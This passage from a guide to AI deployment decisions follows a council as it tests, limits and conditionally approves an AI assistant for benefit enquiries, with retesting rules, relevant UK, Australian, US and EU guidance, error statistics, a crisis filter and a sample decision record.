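*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes two exercises that can test the decision-makers' reasoning. In a "pre-mortem", the team imagines that the system has caused a disaster and identifies which of their judgements was most likely to have been wrong. In the other, someone who doesn't know the case reads a one-paragraph defence of the decision and judges whether the reasoning is sound. Both take little time, and an auditor can read the results later.

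### When an approval runs out

An approval should cover one version of the system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls testing "formal" when testers give the system a fixed version number and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. It warns that some systems continue to learn from use, so their behaviour can change while the version number stays the same. The council should ask its supplier whether the assistant does this. If it does, test results from the day of launch will soon be a poor guide to the system residents are using.

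The council can decide in advance which changes require which tests:

| Event | What the council does |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Repeats the full set of tests, including crisis messages and known attacks |
| Staff change the system prompt or a filter | Repeats the crisis messages and a sample of ordinary questions |
| Benefit rates change | Tests questions about those benefits and checks that the old pages have gone |
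| The assistant gains a power, such as submitting claims | Starts a new assessment from the list of harms |
| A severe error reaches a resident | Stops the assistant, repairs it and tests it on new cases of the same kind |
| A year passes without any of these events | Repeats the full set with fresh questions |

The council should add some new questions each time, because the supplier may have seen the old ones.

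### Law and guidance

Britain's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* is guidance for public bodies. According to CDDO, the Cross-Government Testing Community developed it as a shared baseline that each department can adapt. Teams that follow it set performance targets during planning. After testing, they recommend proceeding, proceeding with conditions, or reworking the system. They must fix safety problems or ask the responsible managers to explicitly accept them, and they keep a written record of the final approval.

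The framework also covers whether staff can control the system in practice. Before launch, teams check that people can override the AI and that the service has a manual fallback, and they find out how long a complete shutdown takes. They should also consider whether staff will lose the skills they need to step in. If the assistant answers all the routine questions for two years, a new phone officer may never learn to answer them herself.

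Australia's technical standard for government AI deals with testing in statements 26 to 30. It covers the whole AI system, including systems that agencies buy. It sets expectations for government agencies but is not an act of parliament.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", the organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so a supplier that says it follows the framework has not told the council how much risk it accepted.

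The EU AI Act, which is already law, will require developers of high-risk systems to test them before putting them on the market, using measures and thresholds that the developers set in advance. Developers will also have to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deployers will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems.

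These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In an EU country, the fraud model would probably count as high-risk, while an assistant that only gives information probably would not. A British council that serves only local residents is normally outside the Act, though its supplier may have to comply to sell in the EU.

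The council must still comply with British law, whatever the test scores or internal approvals. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination, data protection law governs how the council uses residents' details, and accessibility regulations apply to its website. The council could therefore break the law by using an assistant that a blind resident can't operate with a screen reader, even if all the assistant's answers are right.

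Guidance can become legally binding. The council can write parts of the British framework into its contract, which would require the supplier to share test results or give notice of a new model. Legislators can also draw on voluntary policies. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

### The council's decision

The council first compares how often the assistant and its staff make ordinary errors. In the replay of past enquiries, the assistant got 60 of 3,000 wrong, or 2%. A second officer checks 1,000 answers that staff gave and finds 35 wrong, or 3.5%. The measured difference is 1.5 percentage points, and the true difference is probably between 0.3 and 2.7, so the assistant very likely makes fewer errors than staff do on enquiries like these.

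The result is less clear for errors that would cost a resident money. The assistant made 20 of these (0.67%) and staff made 10 (1%), but this difference could easily be chance. The assistant's true error rate could plausibly be 0.35 percentage points higher than staff's, which would mean about 175 more of these errors in 50,000 conversations. The council had decided in advance to accept a rate no more than 0.25 points higher, so the assistant hasn't passed yet.

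Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample of staff answers. The officer therefore checks another 1,000 staff answers and again finds 10 costly errors. The assistant is now at worst about 0.2 points behind the staff, so it passes.

Severe harm is much harder to rule out. The council counts a reply as severely harmful if it could lead to death, serious injury or homelessness, and will tolerate at most one such reply in 10,000 conversations. That would still allow five a month, which many residents would consider too many. By the rule used earlier for test suites, the council would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show that the assistant meets even this limit. At two minutes a reply, staff would need 1,000 hours to read the results. If exactly one test failed, they would need about 47,000 tests in total.

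The assistant failed on 10 of the 200 crisis messages in the replay, and staff judge three of those replies dangerous. Under the council's rule, even one dangerous reply blocks the launch, so the official refuses this version. The team then makes three changes.

It first narrows the task. The assistant will no longer answer questions about evictions, appeals or homelessness, where a wrong deadline could lead to someone losing their home. Residents who ask about these subjects go straight to an officer.

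The team then adds a filter that passes messages from people in crisis to a person. Crisis messages made up 0.2% of last year's enquiries. If the filter catches 95% of them, the assistant will answer a crisis message itself in only 0.01% of conversations, or 1 in 10,000. It would then stay within the limit for these messages even if it mishandled every one that got through:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

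The council now has to show only that the filter misses fewer than 5% of crisis messages. As with the earlier 5% limit, 300 independent tests with no more than 8 failures are enough. The council uses 300 messages that ten councils wrote together, none of which the team had used to build the filter.

The filter misses six crisis messages. Staff read the assistant's replies to them and find none dangerous. The filter's true miss rate could be as high as 3.9%, so at worst the assistant would answer a crisis message on its own in about 1 conversation in 13,000.

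This calculation depends on several assumptions. If crisis messages rise above about 0.25% of conversations, the worst case will exceed the limit. Residents' messages may also be less clear than the ones the councils wrote. An innocent question on a permitted subject could lead to severe harm in a way nobody foresaw.

The filter also creates work. If it wrongly flags 3% of ordinary conversations, officers will receive about 1,500 extra conversations a month once the service is fully open. At ten minutes each, that is 250 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. If the council doesn't pay for the extra officers, people in crisis will wait in a queue and the safeguard will fail.

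The council's last change is to offer the assistant to only 5% of website visitors during office hours, or about 2,500 conversations a month. If severe errors occur at the highest rate the council will tolerate, it should expect one every four months instead of five a month. This exposes fewer people to errors while staff look for faults, but it doesn't make individual replies safer.

The official can now choose between three decisions. "Go" would open the service fully, "go with conditions" would allow only the limited release, and "refuse" would keep the current service until the council had better evidence. The record of the decision fits on one page:

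| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 1.3, with the model, instructions, documents and filters from the final tests |
| Approved use | Information about housing benefit and council tax reduction |
| Excluded uses | Evictions, appeals, homelessness, and any access to claims |
| Ordinary errors | Assistant 2.0%, staff 3.5%; costly errors 0.67% and 1.0%. Pass |
| Severe harm | Limit: 1 in 10,000. Filter missed 6 of 300 crisis messages; none of the 6 replies was dangerous. Pass, on the assumptions above |
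| Evidence from others | Developer's results on help with weapons and hacking, for the same model version |
| Main doubts | Vague signs of distress; few tests in languages other than English |
| Dissent | The welfare rights adviser thinks the crisis messages were too clear. Reply: test 100 vaguer ones before any wider release |
| Decision | **Go with conditions** |
| Conditions | 5% of visitors; office hours only; an officer always free to take over; staff read 200 conversations a week |
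| Stop immediately if | The assistant gives a dangerous reply, or a resident in crisis cannot reach an officer |
| Review if | Crisis messages exceed 0.25% of conversations, or costly errors exceed the agreed margin |
| Retest after | Any change to the model, instructions, filters, benefit rates or powers |
| Decided by | Director of resident services; the head of safeguarding had the power to refuse and did not use it |
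| Approval ends | After three months, or when the supplier replaces the model |
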